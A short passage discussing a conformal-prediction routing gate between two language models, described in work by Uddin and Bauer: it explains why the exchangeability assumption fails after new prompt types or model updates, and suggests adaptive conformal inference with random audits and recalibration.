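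The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration and deployment queries together would make no statistical difference. New kinds of prompt break this assumption, as Uddin and Bauer acknowledge. An update to either model also breaks it, because the calibration labels record what the old versions did. The gate reads only the prompt, so it keeps the same share of queries after such an update, and its output doesn't show that the guarantee no longer holds.

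To handle gradual change, Uddin and Bauer suggest adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the threshold as new results arrive. It needs a steady supply of new labels from both models, which the random audit of kept replies could provide. After a deliberate update to either model, the operator would have to recalibrate before relying on the gate again.
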